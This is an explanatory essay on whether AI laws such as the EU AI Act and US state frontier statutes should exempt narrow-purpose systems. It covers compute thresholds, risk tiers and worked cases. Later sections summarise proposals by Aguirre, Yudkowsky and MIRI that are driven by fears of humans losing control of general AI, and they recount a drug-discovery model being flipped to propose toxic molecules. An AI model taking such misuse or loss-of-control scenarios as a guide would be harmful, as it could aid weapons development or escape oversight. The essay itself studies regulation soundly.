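# Should AI regulation exempt narrow-purpose systems, given that general methods often come from narrow work?

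## What is the argument about exempting narrow AI?

A narrow AI system is built and offered for a single task or a few related ones, such as reading mammograms or transcribing speech. A general-purpose model, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks, and other companies can build it into many products. Some AI laws treat the two differently. The best-known is the European Union's AI Act of 2024, which sets special duties for general-purpose models and leaves many narrow systems with light duties or none.

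One objection to exempting narrow systems is that they can hurt people. A less obvious objection is that researchers developed some of the techniques inside general-purpose models while working on narrow tasks. The transformer, the network design underneath today's large language models, came out of work on machine translation. On this view, a regulator who considered only the product's purpose would have exempted it as a translation program and missed the network design, which mattered most.

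### Method, model and system

Regulation can apply to a technique, a trained model or a product that people use, and people arguing about AI law often mix up the three. The example of a translation program makes them easier to distinguish.

The technique comes first. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the transformer as a way to translate without reading a sentence strictly word by word, as earlier networks did. Its central step is a formula:

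Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V

For each word, the network computes a "query" and compares it with a "key" for every word in the sentence. The better a key matches, the more of its word's "value" goes into the result. Q, K and V are tables of these queries, keys and values, d_k is the length of each query and key, and softmax turns the match scores into weights that add up to one. Nothing in the formula refers to German, or even to language. It is a method, meaning a reusable technique for building or training AI, as are optimisers (procedures for adjusting a network's numbers during training) and training algorithms.

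To get a translator, the team trained a network of this design on about 4.5 million pairs of English and German sentences, using one machine with eight graphics processors (GPUs) for three and a half days. Training produced about 213 million numbers, called parameters, which hold what the network learned. With these parameters, the network scored 28.4 on BLEU, a measure of how closely a translation matches human ones, more than two points above the previous best. The trained parameters and their architecture together make up the model, as Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) define the term in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*.

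Nobody can use the model until somebody adds a text box, a menu of languages and the software that connects them to it. Sun and colleagues reserve the word "system" for the combination of one or more models, an interface to the outside world, and the configuration that joins the parts. The purpose is set at this stage. The same parameters could be used in a phrasebook app for tourists and in a program that translates hospital discharge letters, where a wrong number would do much more harm.

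These boundaries have practical consequences. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT over the personal data used to train its underlying model, GPT-3.5, and allowed the service back once OpenAI had added disclosures. Sun and colleagues point out that the remedy applied to the service, while the data may have remained embedded in the model. Methods are even further removed from the service than models are. The AI Act's list of 68 definitions, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, includes "AI system", "general-purpose AI model" and "floating-point operation", but has no entry for a method. One of the Act's recitals mentions techniques, but only to help determine which software counts as an AI system.

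### Two kinds of transfer

Vaswani and colleagues also tried their design on a second task, constituency parsing, which means marking out the grammatical phrases of a sentence as a tree. They trained a new transformer on about 40,000 sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*, changing only a few settings from the translation work. The parser scored 91.3 out of 100 on F1, a measure that penalizes both wrong phrases and missed ones. With some 17 million more sentences, it scored 92.7, higher than all but two of the earlier parsers the team listed for comparison.

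The parser is an example of method transfer, in which people reuse a technique from one task to build a system for another. Its developers took the translation system's design and trained the parser from scratch on new data, without copying any parameters.

Capability transfer is an improvement in a trained model's ability on tasks it was not trained for. An example would be if training on German sentences had made the same 213-million-parameter translation model better at summarising or arithmetic. The parsing result doesn't show whether this happened. *The European Union could rethink its definition of General Purpose AI Systems*, a post on the OECD's AI site written when the Act was still a draft, proposed a definition that includes capability transfer. It defines a general-purpose system as one that can do or learn to do a range of tasks, "including some for which it was not intentionally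 and specifically trained". The post distinguishes this from bundling. A suite that contains a translator, a transcriber and an image classifier can do many things, but no part benefits from what another has learned.

### Risk tiers and training compute

Risk-tiered regulation sets duties for an AI system according to the harm it could do. The European Commission describes four tiers in the AI Act. The Act bans a few practices outright, including certain kinds of social scoring. Providers of high-risk systems must set up risk management, keep logs, maintain data quality and provide for human oversight. Makers of chatbots and deepfake tools mainly have disclosure duties. The Act sets no duties for the remaining systems, and an estimate from the time of the original proposal put these at 85% of all AI systems. A system's tier depends heavily on its intended purpose, meaning the use its provider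 describes in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. Smith's *A general intended purpose includes all high risk use cases by default* (2026) quotes Commission guidance that puts a system in the high-risk tier if its provider presents it as broadly applicable without excluding high-risk uses. General-purpose models have separate rules, with duties that depend on capabilities, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025). The Parliament and the Council added these rules while negotiating over the Commission's 2021 proposal, which had been about risk tiers.

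Capability is hard to measure, so regulators often use training compute instead, the total arithmetic that goes into training a model. It is counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is roughly one addition or multiplication of numbers with a decimal point. Vaswani and colleagues estimated the compute used to train their model by multiplying the training time (302,400 seconds) by the number of GPUs (8) and the speed of each (9.5 trillion operations a second), which gives about 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The European Commission's *General FAQ* treats 10²³ FLOP as a sign that a model which generates language, images or video is general-purpose. Above 10²⁵ FLOP, the Act presumes that a general-purpose model's capabilities match those of the most advanced ones. The lower threshold has exceptions, and the law firm Freshfields notes that a model that can only transcribe speech does not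 count as general-purpose, however much compute it took to train.

The lower compute threshold is more than four thousand times the compute used to train the 2017 translation program. The largest known training run in Epoch AI's count, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, some twenty million times as much as the translation program. So neither of the Act's two main tests, purpose and compute, would have covered the program in which the transformer first appeared.

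### The argument in premises

The case against exemption then runs as follows.

1. The duties that a law places on an AI system depend on the system's purpose.
2. A system with one narrow purpose usually gets light duties or none.
3. General methods often arise from work on narrow systems.
4. Light treatment of narrow systems therefore leaves a source of general capability ungoverned.

The first premise fairly describes the European tiers. The second needs qualifying because a narrow system can carry heavy duties if its one task is sensitive. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, point out that regulators developed much of their toolkit, including audits and impact assessments, with single-task systems in mind, and had long applied sector rules to such systems in hiring, credit and housing. Narrow systems are, however,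 easier to test. A developer can hold back some examples with known answers, run the system on them and count the errors, and another evaluator can repeat the test. A general-purpose model has no single task to test this way. Easier testing is a reason to regulate many narrow systems more lightly, regardless of where general methods come from.

The third premise is a historical claim, and "often" carries most of its weight. One famous case can't establish it.

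Even if general methods often come from narrow work, it does not follow that lawmakers should end the exemption. A method's later uses may be a reason to regulate those uses without being a reason to regulate the system in which the method first appeared. If translation programs in 2017 had carried every duty that the AI Act now places on high-risk systems, Google would have had to keep logs, document its data and arrange for human oversight of its translator. "Attention Is All You Need" could still have come out the same week with the same formula, and the team could still have released its code publicly. None of those duties would have governed what other people then did with the architecture.

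The argument also changes subject between its second and third premises. The second is about systems that people sell or use, while the third is about work, much of which is research that may never become a product. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A method devised in work on a general model could therefore escape the regulator's attention as easily as one devised for translation, so narrowness isn't the cause.

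Wang and colleagues support the reply about later uses with a broader argument that regulators should focus on what AI does and its consequences, and in most cases leave its technical construction alone. One of their reasons is that the maker of a general tool with many lawful uses can't foresee each use, which is why courts don't hold telephone makers liable for crimes that people plan over the phone. They make this point about general-purpose models, but it applies even more strongly to a formula.

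The critic of exemption has a better point about enforcement, because regulators can govern later uses only if they can find them. Better methods let developers reach the same performance with less training compute, which is called "algorithmic progress". *The Closing Window (2026)* cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If a model takes 10²⁵ FLOP to train today, matching it in two years would take about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP at the slow rate and about 3 × 10²¹ at the fast rate, which is below even the threshold for counting as general-purpose. Regulators can lower their thresholds, but compute would be little help in finding dangerous models if a single consumer GPU were ever enough to train one. Rationing compute may not stop the new methods either, since *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models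 (2025)* concludes that only very tight caps would dramatically slow algorithmic progress.

This gives governments a reason to care about methods, but a much weaker reason to burden narrow products, since the estimates cover algorithmic progress from every source and don't separate out the share that began in narrow work. Wang and colleagues do accept rules tied to technical features, but only when rules about uses are impractical, when the risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology itself, and when the benefits outweigh the harms. They think the danger of catastrophe from general-purpose AI could justify such rules. The attribution requirement would be hard to meet for a method, because the same few lines of algebra are used in the parser, the phrasebook and any dangerous model somebody may build later.

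### What would have to be true

The dispute now comes apart into separate questions, and an answer to one does not settle the others.

One question is whether narrow systems themselves cause harm when people use them. If a hospital's translation program gets doses wrong, that is reason enough to regulate the program, even if nobody ever reuses its code.

One question is whether methods developed for narrow systems transfer to general ones. Evidence about AI research would have to show how much general progress began in narrow work and whether anyone could have predicted at the time which methods would spread. Strong evidence of transfer would support monitoring research or the models that later use its results. It would support duties on the original narrow product only if those duties somehow also applied to the method.

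The remaining question is whether training a model on one task makes it more capable at others. This question is about the trained model, and it is the most direct challenge to the exemption. If training on translation also made a model better at writing computer code, the provider could honestly describe its intended purpose as translation, and a regulator who relied on that description would underestimate what the model could do.

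## Which narrow systems do current laws exempt, and can the line be drawn?

The EU AI Act does not exempt AI systems just for being narrow. It imposes heavy duties on a single-task system if lawmakers listed its use, and otherwise exempts it from most duties. Narrowness matters more in the Act's chapter on general-purpose models, which excludes models that can do only a few tasks, even if they took enormous computing power to train. US state laws on "frontier" AI, meaning the most advanced general models, also exclude narrow models but use a different definition.

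### Most high-risk uses are narrow

A system can enter the AI Act's high-risk tier through product safety law. If a product such as a medical device or a toy needs a safety assessment by an outside body, AI that is the product or performs a safety function inside it is high-risk. Even a system as narrow as software that only reads mammograms is usually high-risk, because European device law requires an outside assessment for most diagnostic software.

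A system can also be high-risk because of what people will use it for. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) cover the eight areas in the Act's Annex III: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and elections. Only the specific uses listed under each area count, such as scoring a person's creditworthiness, evaluating students' work, prioritising emergency calls and estimating whether somebody will reoffend. A developer could build a single-task program for each of these uses.

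A small difference can decide whether a program falls within a listed use. A program that scores a person's credit is high-risk, but one that scores a company from its balance sheet is not. The draft guidelines leave the company-scoring program outside the high-risk tier even when it also assesses an owner who is backing the company's loan. Both programs are narrow, and they might well use the same method.

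Some of the practices that the Act bans are also narrow. The European Commission lists nine banned practices, including emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and "nudification" apps, which make fake sexual images of real people. The Act's tiers therefore don't rank systems from narrow to general. The narrow systems that largely escape regulation are those with no listed use, such as a chess program or a phrasebook for tourists.

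### What counts as a "narrow procedural task"

Part of the confusion comes from the wording of Article 6(3), which lets the provider of a system with a listed use take it out of the high-risk tier. One ground for doing so is that the system performs "a narrow procedural task". This sounds like an exemption for narrow AI, but it covers far less. A provider can rely on any one of four conditions, which the draft guidelines illustrate with examples:

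- The system performs a narrow procedural task. In a visa office, it might turn scanned papers into text, file them in fixed folders and mark exact duplicates.
- The system improves the result of something a person has already finished, for instance by flagging contradictions in a completed report.
- The system detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review. An example is software that looks for anomalies in how a teacher has graded.
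- The system does a preparatory task, such as finding the relevant legal provisions for an official who is about to decide a benefits claim.

All four conditions concern the system's part in a decision, because a system that doesn't materially influence the outcome is thought unlikely to do significant harm. The exception depends little on how broad the technology is. If the visa filing tool also labelled documents "useful" or "less useful", it would lose the exception because that value judgement could affect the case, even though the tool would be no more general than before. The four conditions also don't rule out a filing tool built on a large language model, provided that all it does is file.

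The one exception is that a system with a listed use that profiles people is always high-risk, whichever condition it meets. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their performance at work, health, reliability or likely behaviour. Sorting people by age or height isn't necessarily profiling, but drawing conclusions about them from such facts is. In an example from the draft guidelines, software that checks whether a firm's hiring decisions depart from its earlier pattern could meet the third condition above, but it becomes high-risk if it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics.

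The Commission also closes some obvious loopholes. A provider can't make a system low-risk just by adding a human who approves its output. And it can't avoid the rules by splitting a hiring system into modules that are each harmless alone, because regulators would judge the combination. The same applies to AI agents that work together through linked actions.

Providers assess their own systems against the four conditions, and those that claim the exception must register the system in an EU database, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026). The law firm Osborne Clarke warns in *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) that the exception could be narrower than many providers expect. That seems right, because the Commission wants the conditions read narrowly and treats any specific recommendation about a case as more than preparatory.

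The guidelines are still a draft and could change. The Commission published them on 19 May 2026 and took comments until 23 July. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026*, the Commission has promised a final version by the end of the year, but none seems to have appeared by early December. Even the final version will not bind the courts, since only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

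### The high-risk rules do not apply yet

Most of the high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them. The rules for Annex III uses now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards weren't ready. The European Parliament's research service records that Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026, and the rest are still in development.

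Mayer Brown explains that a system in service before its compliance date comes under the rules only if its design later changes significantly. A hiring tool that a company launches in November 2027 and then leaves unchanged could therefore stay outside the rules for years.

The Omnibus also reduced the tier's scope in ways that favour some narrow systems. An AI function that only assists users or improves a product's performance no longer automatically counts as a safety component if its failure would not endanger anyone. AI in machinery moves to the separate machinery rules, and the Commission must add equivalent protections to those rules by August 2028. For other regulated products, the amended text on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* page allows limits on AI Act duties where the product's own law already protects people at least as well.

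Providers of general-purpose models have had duties since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The EU is now enforcing its rules on general models, while most of its rules on risky narrow systems have yet to take effect.

### When a model is general-purpose

The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model requires "significant generality" and competence at "a wide range of distinct tasks", regardless of how the provider puts the model on the market. The rules for systems, by contrast, depend on the provider's description of the purpose. If a company trained a translation model that also turned out to be good at programming, law and chemistry, calling it a translator would not exempt it from the general-purpose rules.

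The definition depends on what a model can do but contains no test for that. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) say that a precise list of capabilities would not be feasible. The Commission instead uses two criteria that a provider can check easily: whether training used more than 10²³ FLOP, and whether the model can generate language, as text or speech, or turn text into images or video.

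The compute figure comes from one of the Act's recitals, which treats models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, as general. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six operations for each parameter and each token, a token being a word or part of one:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

By this rule, a model with 1 billion parameters reaches 10²³ FLOP after training on about 17 trillion tokens, and a model with 10 billion parameters reaches it after about 1.7 trillion. The Commission had proposed a lower threshold but raised it after consultation, on the grounds that the smaller models it had used as examples were built by academic groups and non-profits purely for research.

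The type of output matters because, in the Commission's view, a model that generates language can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, which gives it a wider range of abilities than any other type of output would. Image and video generators can do less, but the Commission includes them because people can use them to make almost any picture.

A model that meets both conditions is still not general-purpose if it can competently do only a narrow set of tasks, and a model that misses them is general-purpose if it can do a wide range. The Commission calls both situations exceptional, yet nearly all its examples of models outside the rules use 10²⁴ FLOP, ten times the threshold. Models that only read text aloud, write songs, sharpen images or fill in missing parts of images meet both conditions but, like the speech transcriber, are excluded because they can do so little else. Models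 for chess, video games, weather and physical systems don't produce the required kind of output, and they are also too narrow to count as general-purpose.

This exclusion has no upper limit on training compute. Under the Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to pose "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm linked to the most advanced capabilities. Its provider must evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The presumption covers only general-purpose models, so the provider of a weather model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP would have none of these duties.

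A provider whose general model crosses the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, sometimes before training has finished. The provider can argue that the model does not match the most advanced ones, but it must prove this, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. Promising good safeguards is not enough, because reducing a risk does not show that the model never posed it. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. These procedures may be used often. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably pass the threshold within months, and that the Commission had not committed to raising it despite requests from experts and governments.

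### How the US state laws define their targets

Under California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, a "foundation model" must be trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output, and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. It becomes a "frontier model" if its training, including any later fine-tuning (further training), took more than 10²⁶ operations. That threshold is a thousand times the EU's indicator for a general-purpose model and ten times its threshold for systemic risk. The heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including their affiliates' revenue.

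The EU's definition depends on what a model can do, while California's also depends on what the developer designed it to do. If a company built a model for pure mathematics and it unexpectedly became good at a wide range of other tasks, the company could argue under California's definition that it never designed the model for generality. A court might reject that argument, but the EU's definition leaves less room for it.

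New York's RAISE Act began with a broader test. The bill that the legislature passed in 2025 covered any AI model that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million in computing costs to train. It did not require the model to be general, so a chess model trained at that scale would have qualified. Wang and colleagues cite this bill, A6453-B, as an example of muddled drafting because it defined AI broadly enough to include systems that make predictions or decisions, yet its provisions on stolen model weights (a model's trained parameters) were plainly meant for generative models. Later amendments brought the definitions close to California's, including the same $500 million revenue threshold. The law takes effect in January 2027. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is a similar law for large frontier developers that also requires annual independent audits from 2028.

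Wang and colleagues also describe the opposite mistake in New Mexico's HB 60, which required disclosure of the sources of a system's data sets and of the "factors in the data" behind its outputs. This requirement makes sense for a loan-scoring program with a known table of inputs, but it is hard to see how a developer could meet it for a model trained on much of the internet.

### Four cases

The European Commission lists a chess model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP as an example of a model that is not general-purpose, and playing chess is not a listed high-risk use in the EU. California's law doesn't cover the model either, because its threshold is a hundred times more compute. A chess model above that threshold would still be exempt, because its developer would have trained it on chess and designed it to play chess. A company could sell the 10²⁴ FLOP model in all of these places with almost no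 AI-specific duties, and few people would object on the grounds of what a chess program does.

The EU classes a tool that ranks CVs as high-risk because selecting job applicants is a listed use. The tool meets none of the conditions for exemption in Article 6(3). Ranking involves a value judgement, so the task isn't narrowly procedural, and scoring a particular applicant is more than preparation. The tool also evaluates how suitable each person is for a job, which is profiling. In one of the Commission's examples, as described by Mayer Brown, a matching tool is high-risk if its scores are the main input to the decision. Some related tools aren't high-risk, such as one that spots discriminatory wording in a job advertisement.

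The US frontier laws do not apply to such a tool. Its developer must instead consider discrimination law and rules about automated decisions. Wang and colleagues mention New York City's audit requirements and Colorado's 2024 law, which as passed set duties for developers of high-risk systems across many fields.

If the same tool is built on a general-purpose model, it is still high-risk in the EU and nothing changes for the applicant. But a second company now has duties, because the model's provider must give the toolmaker documentation about the model's capabilities and limits.

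The toolmaker itself almost certainly won't become a provider of a general-purpose model. The European Commission would treat it as one only if it modified the model using more than a third of the original training compute. Suppose the original model has 7 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb above, training took about 6.3 × 10²³ FLOP, so the threshold is about 2.1 × 10²³. Fine-tuning the model on a million CVs of a thousand tokens each would take about 4.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, roughly one five-thousandth of that threshold.

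An employer might paste CVs into a general chatbot instead of using the special tool. If the chatbot's provider markets it for everything and doesn't exclude hiring, the draft guidelines would make the chatbot itself a high-risk system. If the provider excludes hiring and the employer uses the chatbot for it anyway, the provider's duties can pass to the employer. California's frontier law could apply to the developer of a large enough underlying model, whether or not anyone used the model for hiring.

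The European rules are less clear about a protein-design model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP. The Commission's closest example is a model of physical systems, and following it would put protein design outside the general-purpose rules. But many protein-design models represent proteins as strings of letters, one for each amino acid, and learn from those strings much as a language model learns from sentences. The Commission counts computer code as text and does not mention protein sequences. If they also counted as text, the model would meet the 10²³ FLOP indicator, and the question would then be whether designing an enzyme, designing an antibody and predicting a protein's shape are distinct tasks or one. Biologists and lawyers could reasonably disagree about that.

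The more natural reading is that the protein model is narrow. In that case the Commission can't designate it either, because it can designate only general-purpose models. Annex III has no entry for biological design, so the model is not high-risk unless somebody builds it into a regulated product such as a medical device. California's law doesn't cover it either, because it used only a hundredth of the required compute. The protein model is therefore regulated as lightly as the chess model, although it could do a very different kind of harm.

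### Can lawmakers define the line?

The law is fairly clear in three of the four cases, and in both CV cases the difference between narrow and general hardly affects how the law treats the tool. This fits Wang and colleagues' preference for regulating uses. In their account, single-task systems that help make decisions about people raise similar worries wherever they appear, chiefly about fairness, transparency and accountability, so one set of rules can cover many of them. A general model can rank tenants, write children's stories, draft contracts and debug code. Each use raises different worries, and all they share are technical features such as model size and training compute. A law aimed at the model therefore tends to be "broad in scope, but shallow in substance".

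In April 2023, while the EU was negotiating the Act, more than fifty AI experts and organisations brought together through the AI Now Institute argued the other side. They urged lawmakers to regulate general-purpose AI throughout its development, not only when somebody applies it. They pointed out that developers make choices about data and design that carry risks into every later product, and warned against letting developers pass on responsibility with a standard legal disclaimer.

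If the model underlying the CV tool picked up a bias against certain names during training, the toolmaker may be able to detect the bias but can't inspect the training data and may have no good way to fix it. A rule about hiring tools would put the whole burden on the company with less power to solve the problem. Wang and colleagues partly accept this point, since they also recommend that regulators look at the entire "risk chain" behind a use and not just at the AI system. The two positions differ mostly over whether the model's developer should have duties before anyone has identified a particular harmful use. For hiring, rules about use plus a duty to share information seem to cover most of what either side wants. Waiting for a harmful use before imposing duties on the developer is much less attractive when the model could help somebody make a weapon.

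If lawmakers want to impose duties on general models, they need a workable definition, and counting tasks is a weak basis for one. The Commission treats "playing chess or video games" as a narrow set of tasks. A model that has learned one racing game fits that description. It is less clear whether the description covers a model that can follow spoken instructions in hundreds of unfamiliar games, some of which involve trading, building cities or flying aircraft. Transcription raises the same difficulty. A model that transcribes a hundred languages, translates between them and identifies the speakers could be doing one task, three or several thousand, depending on how tasks are counted.

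Training methods don't give a clean line either. Wang and colleagues define general-purpose AI mainly by self-supervised training, in which a model learns by predicting hidden parts of unlabelled data. They acknowledge that developers also use self-supervision for some single-task systems, and that BERT, a 2018 language model, was trained this way but doesn't generate fluent text. They do draw one useful distinction, which is that a developer usually has to rebuild a task-specific model from scratch to give it a new task, whereas somebody can adapt a general model without knowing how the original developer built it. By this reasoning, a general model remains general after a company fine-tunes it to rank CVs.

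Earlier drafts of the AI Act show how much depends on the wording. In 2022 the Council, where the EU's national governments negotiate, proposed defining general-purpose systems by what the provider intended. The definition covered systems meant for "generally applicable functions", such as speech recognition and translation. It did not distinguish between a task with many uses and a model with many abilities. A program that could only translate might therefore have counted as general-purpose, because people can use translation almost anywhere.

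The definition proposed on the OECD's AI site distinguishes these, because it covers systems that can do some tasks they were not specifically trained for. The translator would count only if it could also do something else, such as summarise a document, without having been trained to. General models are hard to regulate because nobody can infer their abilities from the purpose of their training, and this definition captures that difficulty better than a compute threshold does.

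It is harder to apply, though. A regulator would need to know what was in the training data, which for a large language model may include examples of nearly every imaginable task. Developers also now deliberately train their models on a great many tasks, which leaves fewer untrained tasks to test. The regulator would also have to decide what counts as a different task. A chess model that can play with the back-row pieces shuffled has arguably done something new, but it would be odd to call it general-purpose.

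The protein model might be classified differently. Suppose its developer trained it only to fill in missing amino acids, and it could then also predict which mutations would stop a protein from working. It would arguably be general-purpose under the OECD site's definition, but the Commission's indicator would probably exclude it because of the kind of output it produces. The developer would discover this extra ability only by testing the model on tasks outside its training, and a company that sells the model for one purpose has little commercial reason to run those tests.

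## Are narrow systems low-risk in themselves?

Some people support lighter regulation of narrow AI because they think a system with one job is easy to test, so strict requirements would cost a lot and add little safety. Others support it because they fear that general AI could end in catastrophe and want companies to build narrow AI instead. Both arguments depend on narrow systems being fairly safe, but some are not.

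### Testing a system with one job

In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of whether software could take over part of this work. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or AI-supported screening. *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026) identifies the software as Transpara. It sorted the scans into those needing one radiologist and those needing two, and helped the radiologists spot suspicious areas.

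The trial's main outcome was interval cancers, which screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last round. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers would call AI no worse if they could rule out an increase of 20% or more, and the upper limit of 1.18 narrowly met that test. But the interval also includes 1, so the trial didn't show that AI reduces interval cancers.

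The trial did show that screening with AI finds more cancers. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening catches, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly clears, was 98.5% in both groups. An earlier analysis of the same trial found the software cut radiologists' reading work by 44%, according to ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026).

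These figures give a rough idea of the harm from delaying such a tool. The AI group had about 82 interval cancers, so a sensitivity of 80.5% implies that screening caught about 338 cancers. The same calculation for the control group gives about 262. A programme that screened 100,000 women without the tool while it waited for paperwork would find about 140 fewer cancers. That probably overstates the harm, because the AI group had 76 more cancers caught at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the extra cancers probably would not have surfaced within two years. Doctors would have found some of them at the next screening, and others might never have caused harm.

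The trial could produce such clear results because the task was fixed. Wang and colleagues point out that evaluators of a task-specific system know in advance what kind of inputs it will get. A mammogram reader only gets mammograms, whereas the benchmark questions used to test a chatbot are often very different from what its users ask. A regulator that can measure a system's errors directly has less need for indirect safeguards, such as paperwork about the training process. Those safeguards also burden small developers most, because they spread the cost over fewer customers.

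But Transpara was already subject to medical device law, and it took a trial of more than 100,000 women to establish how well screening worked with it. That is a good argument for letting strong sector rules replace general AI duties, but not for exempting a diagnostic tool from both.

### Narrow AI as a substitute for general AI

Physicist Anthony Aguirre co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, and wants governments to stop development of the most powerful general AI. In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of his essay *Keep the Future Human*, he argues that people could get nearly everything they want from "Tool AI" that stays under human control. He thinks AI is most dangerous when it combines autonomy (taking many steps without supervision), generality (doing tasks it wasn't specifically trained for) and intelligence (matching human experts). The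 duties he proposes for a system depend on how many of these three properties it has to a high degree.

| Strong in | Duties before training | Duties before release |
|---|---|---|
| None of the three | None | None |
| One | None | Depend on risk and use |
| Two | Register with a national authority | Approved safety case and independent audits |
| All three | Get a safety and security plan approved | Safety case guaranteeing a limit on major harm, plus an off-switch that nobody can remove |
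| Any system above 10²⁷ FLOP in training, or 10²⁰ FLOP per second in use | Prohibited | Prohibited |

A safety case is a documented argument that the risk of serious harm is below a set level. The prohibition in the last row would remain in force until governments agreed internationally to lift it.

Aguirre would also make developers of systems with all three properties strictly liable, so they would pay for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. A developer could keep ordinary, fault-based liability by showing that its system was narrow, weak or passive, but an agency or accredited auditor would have to agree. This test is stricter than the EU's, which relies on the purpose a provider describes.

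AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, counts in this scheme as strong in intelligence only. A driverless car counts as strong in autonomy only, and would stay under existing road-safety regulation. Aguirre thinks such systems can still be harmful. He compares a tool to a chainsaw and uncontrolled general AI to a pet tiger, and he would restrict the public release of tools that give people dangerous knowledge. But a developer could train a protein-design model with 10²⁴ FLOP without reporting it, because his separate reporting rule starts at 10²⁵.

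Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wants a much broader ban. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, a *TIME* article of March 2023, he called for governments to indefinitely stop all large training runs worldwide, including their own. If he could write the laws freely, he might make one exception, for AI "trained solely to solve problems in biology and biotechnology". Developers could not train it on internet text and would have to stop before it began to talk or plan. He would drop the exception immediately if it complicated the ban. In an interview soon afterwards, he connected the idea with enhancing human intelligence, which he thought had some chance of going well.

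MIRI's *A Note on AI for Medicine and Biotech*, published in September 2025, sketches how a team might build such a system. A weak AI would read medical papers and rewrite the facts in a special-purpose language. The team would then train a new AI on those facts alone, because the original papers reveal too much about their human authors and the world outside medicine. The team would abandon the project at the first warning sign, whereas AI companies today tend to patch the problem and continue.

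MIRI still expects that an AI which keeps improving at medicine will "eventually get generally smarter", because general intelligence helps solve some medical problems. It thinks training on programming, AI research or human psychology would make an AI dangerous sooner. It advises against attempting the project at all, since it would trust hardly anyone to run it. If MIRI is right about medicine, a narrow purpose only delays the danger, but MIRI argues this from first principles and reports no experiment in the note.

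Neither proposal supports an exemption based on intended purpose. Suppose a company builds a drug-discovery assistant on a large language model. Its purpose is narrow, but the model learned from internet text and can talk and plan, so it would fail Yudkowsky's conditions. Aguirre would ask what the assistant could do, regardless of what the company sold it for. Both men are mainly concerned with humans losing control of AI. A narrow system may be much safer in that respect and still help someone do terrible things on purpose. Biology, the field Yudkowsky would have spared, is an obvious place for that to happen.

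### Drug discovery in reverse

In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues published an experiment with a drug-discovery model designed to propose new molecules and avoid those it predicted would be toxic. When they changed the model to favor toxicity instead, it listed tens of thousands of candidate toxic molecules within hours, some known and some new (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*).

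The researchers did not make any of the molecules, and a molecule predicted to be poisonous may be harmless or impossible to produce. But the experiment is a serious problem for the idea that narrow systems are low-risk. The change did not make the model more general, because it was still designing molecules. Its developers had accurately described it as a drug-discovery tool. Better testing wouldn't have helped, because accurate predictions of toxicity help people find poisons as well as avoid them.

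### Biological design tools

Since then, researchers have produced many more specialised biological tools, which predict or design proteins, genes and even whole genomes. Chan and colleagues cite a count of 1,107 such tools in 76 countries, with almost as many released in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* describes a closer assessment of 57 leading tools. RAND, a research organisation, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, rated 13 of them "Red", meaning high concern about misuse, and 15 "Amber", meaning they need case-by-case assessment. Several of the Red tools could predict mutations that might help a pandemic pathogen escape immunity.

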